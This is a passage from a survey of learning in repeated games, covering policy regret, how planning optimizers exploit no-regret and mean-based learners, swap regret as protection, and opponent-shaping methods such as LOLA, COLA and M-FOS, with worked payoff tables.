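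Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether it would help if partners always recovered from the learner's early moves. With such partners, which they call open-ended, a learner that commits to an action at any point gets the same long-run average payoff as if it had played that action from the start.

Recovery can take arbitrarily long against fictitious play in games where both players share the same payoffs. Suppose the players score 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, and the learner has chosen action 1 for 1,000 rounds. Fictitious play will keep choosing action 1 until the learner has chosen action 2 more than 1,000 times. A learner that tried action 2 for 500 rounds would score nothing and might conclude that the action was worthless, although in the long run it scores 1 a round. Earlier guarantees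 assumed a limit on how long such a test must last, so they don't cover fictitious play in these games.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in this matching game with N ≥ 3 actions, for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner against which it earns less than the best constant action would. The average shortfall is at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round, which is 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, out of a maximum payoff of 1.

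The proof constructs a different partner for each learner. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, a learner that has settled on any other action earns 0.1 a round and gets no evidence that the neglected action would pay 1.

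If the learner never stops switching, the partner estimates how long the learner will stay with its current action, plays at random for that long, and then starts to match it. A learner that stayed with any action would eventually earn a payoff of 1 per round, but this learner almost always switches too early. A learner that might either settle or keep switching does badly against at least one of these partners.

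The result describes a worst case in which the partner has to know the learner's algorithm. For learners that might do either, the partner may also need a strategy that no computer program can carry out. The paper left open whether some program could do well against every computable open-ended partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest excluding partners whose adaptation makes no sense given what they expect the learner to do. For instance, a partner certain that the learner will always choose one action has no reason to prepare a punishment for choosing the other. They leave finding an algorithm with a guarantee under this assumption to future work.

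Others have kept the memory limit and added conditions. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) study games whose state changes with play. They show that if the learner has too many possible strategies, learning can need an impractical amount of data even against an opponent with bounded memory and a fixed way of responding. They obtain policy regret proportional to √T by also requiring the opponent to respond similarly to similar strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends the approach to games in which the players see only part of the state, and again assumes a fixed response to the learner's last m strategies.

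### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues define a measure for repeated games that allows richer comparisons than a constant action. Repeated Policy Regret holds the opponent's strategy fixed instead of its moves, where a strategy is the whole rule that turns each history of play into probabilities for the next move. Let V(π, σ) be the player's expected total payoff over T rounds when it follows strategy π and the opponent follows σ. The regret is

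max V(π′, σ) − V(π, σ),

where the maximum is over a chosen set of comparison strategies π′. All three strategies can depend on the history and can change during the match.

When two tit-for-tat players meet for 100 rounds, either player's best alternative is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302 points instead of 300. Defecting any earlier gains 2 points in that round but loses at least 3 in the next. The Repeated Policy Regret is therefore 2 however long the match lasts, while external regret grows by 2 every round.

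Low regret is impossible if the comparison strategies are too flexible. Liu and colleagues prove this with a game where the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent has chosen. The opponent always chooses the side the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time. A comparison strategy that could change freely from round to round would get every guess right. The total change in the comparison strategy must therefore grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The comparison strategy must also not have perfect memory, because one unchanging rule could then count the rounds and specify a separate guess for each.

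The opponent's memory must also be limited, and letting it see only the last few rounds isn't enough. Grim trigger, for example, can be written as a rule that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. After the first defection, the rule's own defection in each round makes it defect in the next. Liu and colleagues build a similar opponent, which chooses an action based on the learner's first move and then keeps repeating it. A learner that can't tell in advance which first move leads to cooperation will have regret that grows in proportion to T.

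They therefore replace the limit on memory with a requirement that the influence of old rounds fade exponentially. If two histories agree on their last k rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be within a factor of 1/(1 − γ^(k+1)) of its probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1.

This condition is strict because with k = 0 it covers any two histories, so an action that is possible after one history must be possible after all of them. Tit-for-tat violates it, since it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. Liu and colleagues therefore motivate their measure with a strategy outside the class of opponents they assume.

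### Three algorithms and a Stag Hunt

Minimising Repeated Policy Regret is difficult because a late payoff depends on the product of probabilities chosen in many earlier rounds. Improving this product step by step can lead to a strategy that is better than similar strategies but far from the best. Liu and colleagues propose three algorithms.

- **Optimisation oracle.** This algorithm assumes access to a subroutine that solves such optimisation problems. It shows that low regret is achievable under the conditions on memory and change, but the subroutine may be computationally intractable.
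- **Local regret.** This algorithm minimises a simpler quantity, which adds up the gains from changing strategy in one round while keeping the original strategy in all the others. Each update is a small gradient step. The bound contains a factor that grows with the number of possible histories, which in a 2×2 game is 4^(m+1), or 256 for m = 3. For two players, γ must also be at most 1/8. An opponent that cooperates half the time after one history can then cooperate no more than about 56% of the time after any other.
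- **Markov game.** This algorithm treats the last M rounds as the state of a larger game and chooses how often each combination of state and moves should occur. It minimises Repeated Policy Regret directly, but the opponent must change its strategy slowly and give every action some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that makes the wrong move 5% of the time would qualify. Halving the target for regret per round multiplies the required number of rounds by 16 if the total amount of change stays the same.

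They tested the local-regret algorithm in a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can catch a hare alone:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **Hare** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both players choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare. Hare is the safer choice, because stag has a higher expected payoff only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 2/3. Liu and colleagues used the algorithm for both players, with random starting strategies and memories of one, two and three rounds. They did 10,000 runs of 100,000 iterations each. They report that minimising local regret led more often to the better equilibrium, in which each player's payoff is 1 instead of 0.5.

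The experiment covers only self-play, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do against a different learner. The Stag Hunt is also an easier test than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Once both players choose stag, neither has a reason to switch, even in a single round, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts only if defection has later consequences.

### What an evaluator can compute

An evaluator can calculate external regret from the payoff table and the record of play, so it is easy to report for every match in a tournament. A learner that sees the opponent's moves can also calculate it during the match. Swap regret, which matters as a defence against exploitation, can be calculated from the same information, but it also holds the opponent's moves fixed.

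Calculating policy regret requires knowing how much each constant action would have earned if the learner had played it from the first round, with the opponent reacting to it. If the opponent is a program, the evaluator can restart it and play those matches. In rock-paper-scissors that means three extra matches, each repeated often enough to average out the opponent's randomness.

The number of strategies to compare against grows quickly with how many rounds they can remember. In a game with two actions per player, a deterministic strategy that remembers one round needs an opening move and a reply to each of four outcomes, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such strategies. With a memory of two rounds there are 2²¹, or about two million. An evaluator can't rerun the game with every one of them, and has to search for a good one or compute one from a model of the opponent.

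If the opponent is a person or someone else's private system, the evaluator may have to rely on a model of it, and any error in the model carries over into the regret. An alternative, which Crandall calls experienced regret, uses only the record of play. It compares the learner's average payoff with the average payoff it got when using its most successful strategy. This works against opponents whose response to a strategy soon stops depending on earlier play, but many learners don't meet that condition. After 50,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against S, all the algorithms had low experienced regret, but their payoffs differed widely.

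An evaluator who only wants to rank algorithms against the same opponent doesn't need policy regret. For a given game, opponent, match length and set of comparison strategies, the benchmark is a constant, so policy regret gives the same order as total payoff. In the tit-for-tat example, both measures separate the two players by 196 points. The benchmark does help the evaluator judge how good a score is. A score of 100 is the most anyone can earn in 100 rounds against an opponent that always defects, but only a third of what constant cooperation earns against tit-for-tat.

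Crandall used such a benchmark to test four algorithms against twelve opponents in ten games. His measure, disappointment, extends policy regret to comparison strategies that can adapt. Over the first 1,000 rounds, none of the four algorithms had low disappointment against any of the reinforcement-learning opponents. Exp3 guarantees low external regret, but it did worst of the four against every opponent.

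## How much can a player gain by knowing that the other is learning?

A learner with low external regret can still do badly against an opponent that reacts to its moves, and the opponent can do even better if it knows how the learner adapts. The optimizer, as researchers call this better-informed opponent, knows the learner's payoffs and learning rule and can plan its moves for a whole match, while the learner follows its algorithm.

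The question arose in work on auctions. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a 2018 result by Braverman and colleagues. If a buyer bids repeatedly using a common type of learning algorithm, the seller can extract the buyer's full surplus, which is more than any fixed auction would earn. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis to any two-player game with a payoff table.

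### Committing to a strategy

The optimizer's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing to a strategy when the other player best-responds to it. In the tables below, the optimizer is the row player and its payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The optimizer earns 1 more from Top than from Bottom in either column, so the only equilibrium of a single round is Top and Left, where it earns 2. If the optimizer commits to Bottom, the learner's best reply is Right, and the optimizer earns 3. If it commits to playing each row half the time, the learner earns an average of 0.5 from either column. By convention, ties go in the optimizer's favour, so the learner chooses Right and the optimizer averages 3.5. This is the Stackelberg value, because playing Top any more often would make Left the learner's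 better reply.

Against a learning algorithm, the optimizer can play the same mixed strategy in every round, without announcing it, and let the learner find the best reply. Deng and colleagues prove that, in a long enough match, this earns an average payoff as close as the optimizer likes to the Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret.

The proof first breaks the tie, for example by having the optimizer play Bottom 60% of the time. The learner then earns an average of 0.6 from Right and 0.4 from Left, so each round of Left adds 0.2 to its regret. Multiplicative weights has a total regret of at most about 527 over 100,000 rounds with two actions, so the learner can play Left in at most about 2,600 of them. The optimizer earns 3.4 per round when the learner plays Right and 1.4 when the learner plays Left, so it averages at least about 3.35.

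A mixture nearer to half and half would give the optimizer a higher payoff against Right, but the learner would lose less from each mistake and so make mistakes more often. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that with the best compromise between these effects, the optimizer's total shortfall from the Stackelberg value grows like √(T × R), where R is the bound on the learner's regret. If R grows like √T, the shortfall grows like T^(3/4), and no optimizer can do essentially better against every learner with that regret.

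The theorem requires that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the learner's other actions does at least as well against everything the optimizer might play. Otherwise the optimizer might be unable to break a tie in favour of the reply it wants.

### A plan that beats the Stackelberg value

An optimizer can earn much more against some learners by changing its play at the right moment. Deng and colleagues prove this for mean-based learners, which almost never play an action that would have earned much less in total than another against the opponent's past moves. In a match of T rounds, a mean-based learner plays any action whose total trails another's by more than γT with probability at most γ, where γ is small and shrinks towards zero as T grows. Multiplicative weights and common variants of Exp3 are mean-based.

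Their example has three columns. The 0.1 below stands for a small constant that in their version shrinks with the length of the match.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets 0 from Left, −2 from Mid, and at most 0 from Right.

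Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds of a 1,000-round match and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the column with the highest total.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Optimizer's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
| 775 | −225 | −225 | 0 | 450 |
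| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The learner plays Left for the first 500 rounds, which is its best response to Top. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner starts losing 1 a round with Left, but Left still has the highest total payoff for another 50 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, and the optimizer earns 2 a round. Mid would earn the learner 1 in each of these rounds, but its total is so low after 500 rounds of Top that it catches up with Right only as the match ends.

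The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, and the average approaches 1 as the constant shrinks. Actual mean-based learners shift their probabilities gradually, so the optimizer loses some rounds, but their share of the match approaches zero as matches get longer. The plan depends on when the match ends, because another 500 rounds of Bottom would put Mid ahead and lose the optimizer 1,000 points.

The learner's external regret is 0. The learner earned 50 points by playing Left against Top, lost them in the next 50 rounds, and earned nothing from Right, for a total of 0. No single column would have earned more over the whole match.

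### Swap regret as protection

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, in all the rounds where it played that action, with some other action. If bₜ is the learner's action in round t, aₜ is the optimizer's, and u is the learner's payoff, the swap regret is

max Σₜ [u(aₜ, φ(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where the maximum is over all rules φ that assign a replacement to each action. External regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the match above, replacing Right with Mid in the last 450 rounds and leaving Left alone would have gained 450 points, so the swap regret is 450.

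Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, for example, the optimizer played its rows in certain proportions. If Right was not nearly a best reply to that mixture, the learner could have gained a lot by swapping it for another action, and its swap regret would be high. So Right was nearly a best reply, and the optimizer could have committed to the same mixture. The optimizer's average payoff in those rounds is therefore at most about the Stackelberg value, and the same holds for the rounds with each of the learner's other actions.

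Hartline explains how such a learner avoids the trap in the three-column game. For each action, it keeps a separate record of payoffs from the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record for Right, which shows almost immediately that Mid would have been better. The 500 rounds of Top are in the record for Left, so they no longer count against Mid. Blum and Mansour published a method in 2005 that can turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

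A learner with only two actions gets this protection automatically. Apart from leaving both actions unchanged, it has three possible swaps: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. Always playing the first action changes only the rounds in which the learner played the second, and vice versa, so the gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains. If external regret is low, neither of those gains is large, so swap regret is low too. The example therefore needs three columns.

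The protection can take a long time to arrive. Hartline gives a game in which the learner has little reason to avoid the action that the optimizer wants, shown here with his small constant set to 0.01:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, because Right is the learner's best reply whenever the optimizer plays Up with positive probability. But if the optimizer always plays Up and the learner plays Left half the time, the optimizer earns 0.5 a round, while the learner's regret is only 0.005 a round. The regret bound for multiplicative weights stays above 0.005 a round until the match has lasted about 110,000 rounds.

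Low swap regret is also not enough to prevent manipulation in games where players hold private information or make several moves in each round. Later researchers have defined stronger measures for these games. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that minimises one of them, profile swap regret. Keeping profile swap regret low guarantees that an optimizer can't manipulate the learner.

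### The small gains left in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, or any game where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the optimizer can't average more than the value of the game in the long run against a learner with low external regret. This is because the learner's Nash regret can't exceed its external regret.

A player who knows the other is learning can still gain something in a match of ordinary length. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) analyses an optimizer facing a learner that uses exponential multiplicative weights, where each action's weight is e^(η × its total payoff). For example, suppose the optimizer wins 1 if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses 1 otherwise. The optimizer plays heads in round 1 and breaks even on average, because the learner is equally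 likely to choose either side. The learner then leans towards tails, so the optimizer plays tails in round 2 and earns tanh(η) on average. This makes the learner's totals equal again, and the optimizer repeats the two moves.

With η = 0.1, this earns about 0.05 points a round for as long as the match continues, or 50 points in 1,000 rounds. A smaller step size reduces this gain but lets the optimizer gain in another way, because the learner takes longer to abandon actions that are bad against the optimizer's equilibrium strategy. In a continuous-time version of the game, Assos and colleagues show that the optimizer's total gain above the game's value is at most ln(m)/η against a learner with m actions. A step size proportional to 1/√T keeps both gains to around √T over T rounds.

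The optimizer hardly needs to plan in zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers an optimizer that plays the best response in every round. It earns at least the value of the game each round, and no plan can earn more than that value summed over all rounds plus the learner's regret. Playing the best response therefore comes within that regret of the best possible plan.

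### What the optimizer has to know

The optimizer in these results knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimizer without this knowledge can't always reach the Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner's algorithm has low regret. They construct two games with the same payoffs for the optimizer and different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some low-regret learner will hold it below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. This is possible because a low-regret learner can still have some regret, which lets it respond in ways that hide its payoffs from the optimizer.

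The optimizer doesn't need to know the learner's exact payoffs. Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all its payoffs in one row, doesn't change its best replies, so an estimate that is accurate apart from such changes is enough. The optimizer can use a small share of the match to explore and then commit to a mixture that leaves some margin for error, like the 60% in the first example.

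An optimizer can infer a learner's payoffs more easily if it knows the learner's update rule. Suppose the learner in the three-column game uses the exponential form of multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, and the optimizer plays Top once. The learner's odds of playing Left over Mid rise by a factor of about 1.116. Dividing the natural logarithm of that factor by 0.1 gives 1.1, which is how much more Left pays than Mid against Top. By playing each row once, the optimizer could learn every payoff difference it needs. Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to learners that add random noise to their updates, which the optimizer can average out over repeated rounds. They assume that the optimizer sees the learner's probabilities as well as its moves.

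An optimizer that knows only that the learner is mean-based may need exponentially many rounds to approximate the Stackelberg value, because such a learner doesn't forget its past quickly, according to *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025). An optimizer also benefits from knowing which kind of regret the learner minimises. The Stackelberg strategy is the best response to a learner with low swap regret but may not be against one with only low external regret, according to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026).

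### How hard it is to find the best plan

Even an optimizer that knows everything has to plan its play. Against a mean-based learner, it can predict the next move almost entirely from the running totals. Deng and colleagues treat these totals as the coordinates of a point. Each mixture the optimizer plays moves the point in a fixed direction, and the learner plays the action with the largest coordinate. A plan is then a path, and the best path spends as much time as possible in regions where the learner's action gives the optimizer a high payoff. In the three-column game, the path runs through Left's region, crosses into Right's, and ends on the border of Mid's. Deng and colleagues prove that the best path gives the highest average payoff that a plan fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner, but they leave open how to compute it.

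Later work shows that no efficient method can find the optimizer's best plan in games in general, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Assos and colleagues proved a first version in 2024 for learners that use fictitious play, but the loss in their proof was only one point over the whole match. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved that against learners that use multiplicative weights, an efficient optimizer must in some games fall short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to a broad class of mean-based learners and showed that randomising doesn't help the optimizer.

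The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network with no two linked. In the game, the optimizer has to spend rounds on a point before it can collect a reward from it, and the learner has extra actions that reduce the reward if the optimizer spends rounds on two linked points. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a large unlinked set.

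These results give little reason to think a learner is safe from exploitation in small games. They are worst-case results for games whose number of actions grows with the length of the match. Researchers have found efficient methods for optimizing against a learner in games with two actions per player and in several kinds of auction and contract. In the three-column game, the optimizer only needs to choose two rows and when to switch between them.

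### When there are several learners

Some of the guarantees fail on both sides when the optimizer faces more than one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 if they coordinate and 0 if they don't. The optimizer has only one action, and its payoff depends on what the learners do:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 |
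| **B** | −1 | 0 |

The learners coordinate on T and L or on B and R. In every Nash equilibrium between them, the optimizer averages 0. But the learners can also cycle through T and L, then B and R, then B and L. The optimizer then averages −1/3, and neither learner has any regret, even when regret is measured separately for each action. D'Andrea proves that the optimizer can still secure a lower benchmark, based on the worst correlated equilibrium between the learners, where their moves may depend on each other, as they do in this cycle.

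With more than two players, the learners also lose protection against manipulation. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner knows more than any of them. Even if every seller's algorithm has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its play over time. They construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them, but each algorithm must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that this much computation is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of computing equilibria.

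### Choosing an algorithm for an unknown opponent

Low swap regret limits what an optimizer can earn, but it doesn't necessarily maximise what the learner earns. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) ask which algorithm a learner should choose if it knows its own payoffs but has only a list of possible payoffs for its opponent and the probability of each. They assume the opponent knows the algorithm and plans its moves to maximise its own payoff.

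They use the following game to show that requiring low swap regret can be too strict. Their small constant is set to 0.1, and the optimizer is again the row player.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0, 0 | 0, 7.1 | 3, 7 |
| **S** | 1, 3 | 1, 2.1 | 0, 1 |

The learner always earns more from B than from C, so a learner with low swap regret almost never plays C. The optimizer's best plan is then to play S, and the learner replies with A. The optimizer earns 1 per round and the learner earns 3.

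Suppose instead that the learner offers to alternate between C and A while the optimizer alternates between R and S. The optimizer averages 2 and the learner averages 5. The learner still has no external regret, because always playing B against the same moves would have earned only 4.6. Its swap regret is 0.05 per round, since it could have earned 7.1 instead of 7 whenever it played C. By giving up this small gain, it gets an opponent willing to play R. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner switches permanently to an algorithm with low swap regret, which preserves its guarantee against any opponent.

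The learner would do even better against this optimizer by always playing C, because the optimizer would reply with R and the learner would get 7 a round. But the learner would then have external regret of 0.1 a round, and it would get only 1 a round against an opponent that preferred S. Requiring low regret against everyone lowers the learner's payoff against an opponent whose payoffs it has guessed correctly.

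These results come from describing an algorithm by its menu, the set of long-run frequencies of joint moves that an opponent can bring about against it. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every algorithm with low external regret contains it. An algorithm with low swap regret therefore gives an opponent the fewest options of any low-regret algorithm. The learner can do better by adding options that the opponent prefers and that also give the learner a higher payoff. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compute the best additions efficiently from the list of possible opponents.

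Dropping the requirement of low regret makes the choice harder. The method for maximizing average payoff is then efficient only if either the game or the list of opponents is small. A simpler approach works for maximizing the worst-case payoff. The learner starts with a high target payoff and lowers it each time the opponent's play proves that it is out of reach.

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that multiplicative weights is sometimes a poor choice whatever the learner believes about its opponent. In one game where the optimizer has two actions and the learner has three, another algorithm does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every possible optimizer and better against some.

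### Testing for the weakness

In a zero-sum game, a learner's low external regret limits how much any opponent can win. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret also holds the opponent to the Stackelberg value in the long run, even in a general-sum game. In other general-sum games, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note, a regret guarantee alone doesn't limit what a planning opponent can earn.

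Matches against other learners may not reveal that an algorithm can be exploited, because an opponent that follows its own past payoffs won't usually spend the first half of a match preparing to exploit it in the second. Exploitation can still happen without a plan when one learner adapts more slowly than the other, and some researchers train algorithms specifically to steer their opponents. High swap regret in a match is a warning, but low swap regret shows only that this particular opponent didn't exploit the learner.

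The final scores can also overstate how much a learner loses by adapting slowly. The optimizer won the three-column match by 900 points to 0. But the learner would also have earned 0 if the optimizer had committed to playing each row half the time and the learner had replied with Right, so the optimizer's extra points didn't come from the learner.

For a small game, an evaluator can build a planning opponent by trying every two-stage plan. With two rows and one switch, allowed after any tenth of the match, there are 18 plans. Against the learner in the three-column example, the best plan is to switch from Top to Bottom halfway through, which earns 900 points. Switching 100 rounds later earns 680, and switching 100 rounds earlier earns only 320, because Mid then takes the lead with 200 rounds left.

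## What happens when algorithms are designed to influence each other's learning?

The optimizers in the previous section planned a whole match around a learner that did not plan in return. Other algorithms change their play gradually as they learn, and choose each change partly for its effect on what the other player learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, the method on which many later shapers build.

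### The extra term in LOLA

In LOLA's repeated-game experiments, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Tit-for-tat and constant defection are examples of such policies. The players use their policies for an episode of many rounds and then adjust them.

A naive learner treats the other player's policy as fixed and changes each of its own numbers in the direction that raises its payoff. If x is one of those numbers, V₁ the learner's expected payoff and δ its step size, the update is

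x ← x + δ · ∂V₁/∂x.

LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take such a step too. The opponent will change its own number y by η · ∂V₂/∂y, where V₂ is its payoff and η its step size. Each unit of change in y is worth ∂V₁/∂y to the LOLA player. LOLA therefore adds a term for the way x affects the opponent's next step:

x ← x + δ · (∂V₁/∂x + η · ∂V₁/∂y · ∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

The last factor measures how changing x affects the opponent's incentive to change y. If the opponent's policy has several parameters, LOLA computes one such product for each and adds them up.

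The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1) can illustrate the term's effect. Suppose the LOLA player cooperates with probability a after the opponent has cooperated and with probability b after the opponent has defected. The opponent cooperates with the same probability y in every round, and a, b and y all start at 1/2. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so the ordinary gradient is negative (−0.75) for both a and b, and a naive learner lowers both.

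An increase in y is worth 3.5 per unit to the LOLA player. Raising a increases the opponent's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, and raising b reduces it by 4. With η = 0.1, the full gradient is −0.75 + 0.1 × 3.5 × 3 = 0.30 for a and −0.75 − 0.1 × 3.5 × 4 = −2.15 for b. The LOLA player thus starts to reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does. A player with no memory of the previous round couldn't do this, because it would have a single probability of cooperating, and raising that probability would only make defection more tempting for the opponent.

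The LOLA player needs the opponent's payoffs, current policy and step size to compute the extra term. It must also be correct in assuming that the opponent follows its own payoff gradient. One variant estimates the opponent's policy from its moves, but performs somewhat worse. Foerster and colleagues tested both versions in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid collect red and blue coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA players took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's policies and about 60% when they had to estimate them. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the same two-part gradient applies when the opponent's learning changes its beliefs instead of its policy parameters.

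### What LOLA earned

Foerster and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Over 50 runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98 a round. Two LOLA players averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

They also tested matching pennies, the zero-sum coin game from the previous section. Naive learners never settled on the equilibrium of choosing each side half the time, while LOLA players did so in 98.8% of cases. When the players had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the share of tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell to 66.4%, and the share of equilibrium play in matching pennies fell to 93.2%.

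In a direct match, LOLA scored −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Switching from naive learning to LOLA therefore raises a player's score against either opponent, from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against LOLA. The naive learner also scores higher against LOLA than against another naive learner.

LOLA also played a round robin against two kinds of Q-learning and two policy hill-climbing methods, which gradually shift probability towards better actions. Each match lasted 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies.

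Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA. A second-order version, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, earned −1.17 against it, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against itself. They cautioned that methods with a wider search than gradient steps might still exploit it.

### Why a shaper can cooperate with its copy and exploit others

A player who wants a learner to cooperate must make cooperation more rewarding than defection, but doesn't have to share the gains equally. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that extortion strategies, which remember only the previous round, can systematically reward cooperation while keeping a larger share of the gains.

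In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating alone, 5 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, one extortion strategy cooperates with probability 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after those respective outcomes. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it earns 3.73 a round and the opponent earns 1.91. An opponent who always defects ends up with 1 a round, so a learner that tries to raise its own payoff has a reason to cooperate, although it then earns about half as much as the extortioner.

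Two copies of this strategy do badly against each other. Sooner or later both defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again. But if both players are still learning, each can raise its score by drawing the other into cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work to explain cooperation between shapers in this way. The naive learner gives in because it doesn't try to influence the extortioner. When both players try to influence each other, each pushes the other's policy towards cooperation.

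An algorithm that shapes its opponent's learning to maximise its own payoff can cooperate fairly with a copy of itself but extort a naive learner, so a good self-play score doesn't show how it will behave against other algorithms.

### When both players assume that the other is naive

When two LOLA players meet, each wrongly expects the other to take an ordinary gradient step, which can leave both worse off. In the Tandem game, the players choose numbers x and y and try to minimise their losses, (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners stop wherever x + y = 1, with a combined loss of 0. A LOLA player expects that raising its own number will make the other player lower theirs, so both raise their numbers. With η = 0.1, the update above settles only where x + y = 1.25, with a combined loss of 0.625.

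One possible remedy is to model the opponent as a LOLA player, then as a LOLA player who models a LOLA player, and so on. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved that if this sequence of updates converges, then under mild conditions the two players' assumptions about each other are correct. But it doesn't always converge. In the Tandem game with a step size of 1, the predicted step roughly doubles with each level. Their method, also called COLA, trains two neural networks to produce updates that are each the correct look-ahead response to the other.

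Willi and colleagues proved that players with consistent assumptions about each other can still leave the stable points of the Tandem game, contradicting the earlier view that inconsistency caused the problem. They call the behaviour arrogant because each player tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself.

COLA did bring some practical benefits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it came close to the best total payoff when its look-ahead step was large, although all the methods defected when the step was small. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With large steps, COLA players swerved, while players using either the common approximate form of LOLA or Stable Opponent Shaping crashed. Stable Opponent Shaping corrects LOLA's update so that it converges to stable points, but it still assumes a naive opponent.

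### Learning to shape over a whole match

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) extended the horizon to 100 steps. Its method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. In each turn, M-FOS observes both players' latest policies and picks its own policy for the next episode, and then the opponent updates by its own rule. M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequences of policies lead to the highest total payoff, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs or learning rule.

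The table gives each row algorithm's average payoff per round against each column algorithm, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from the LOLA experiments.

| | M-FOS | LOLA | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.51 |
| **LOLA** | −2.09 | −1.09 | −1.30 |
| **Naive learner** | −2.14 | −1.52 | −1.98 |

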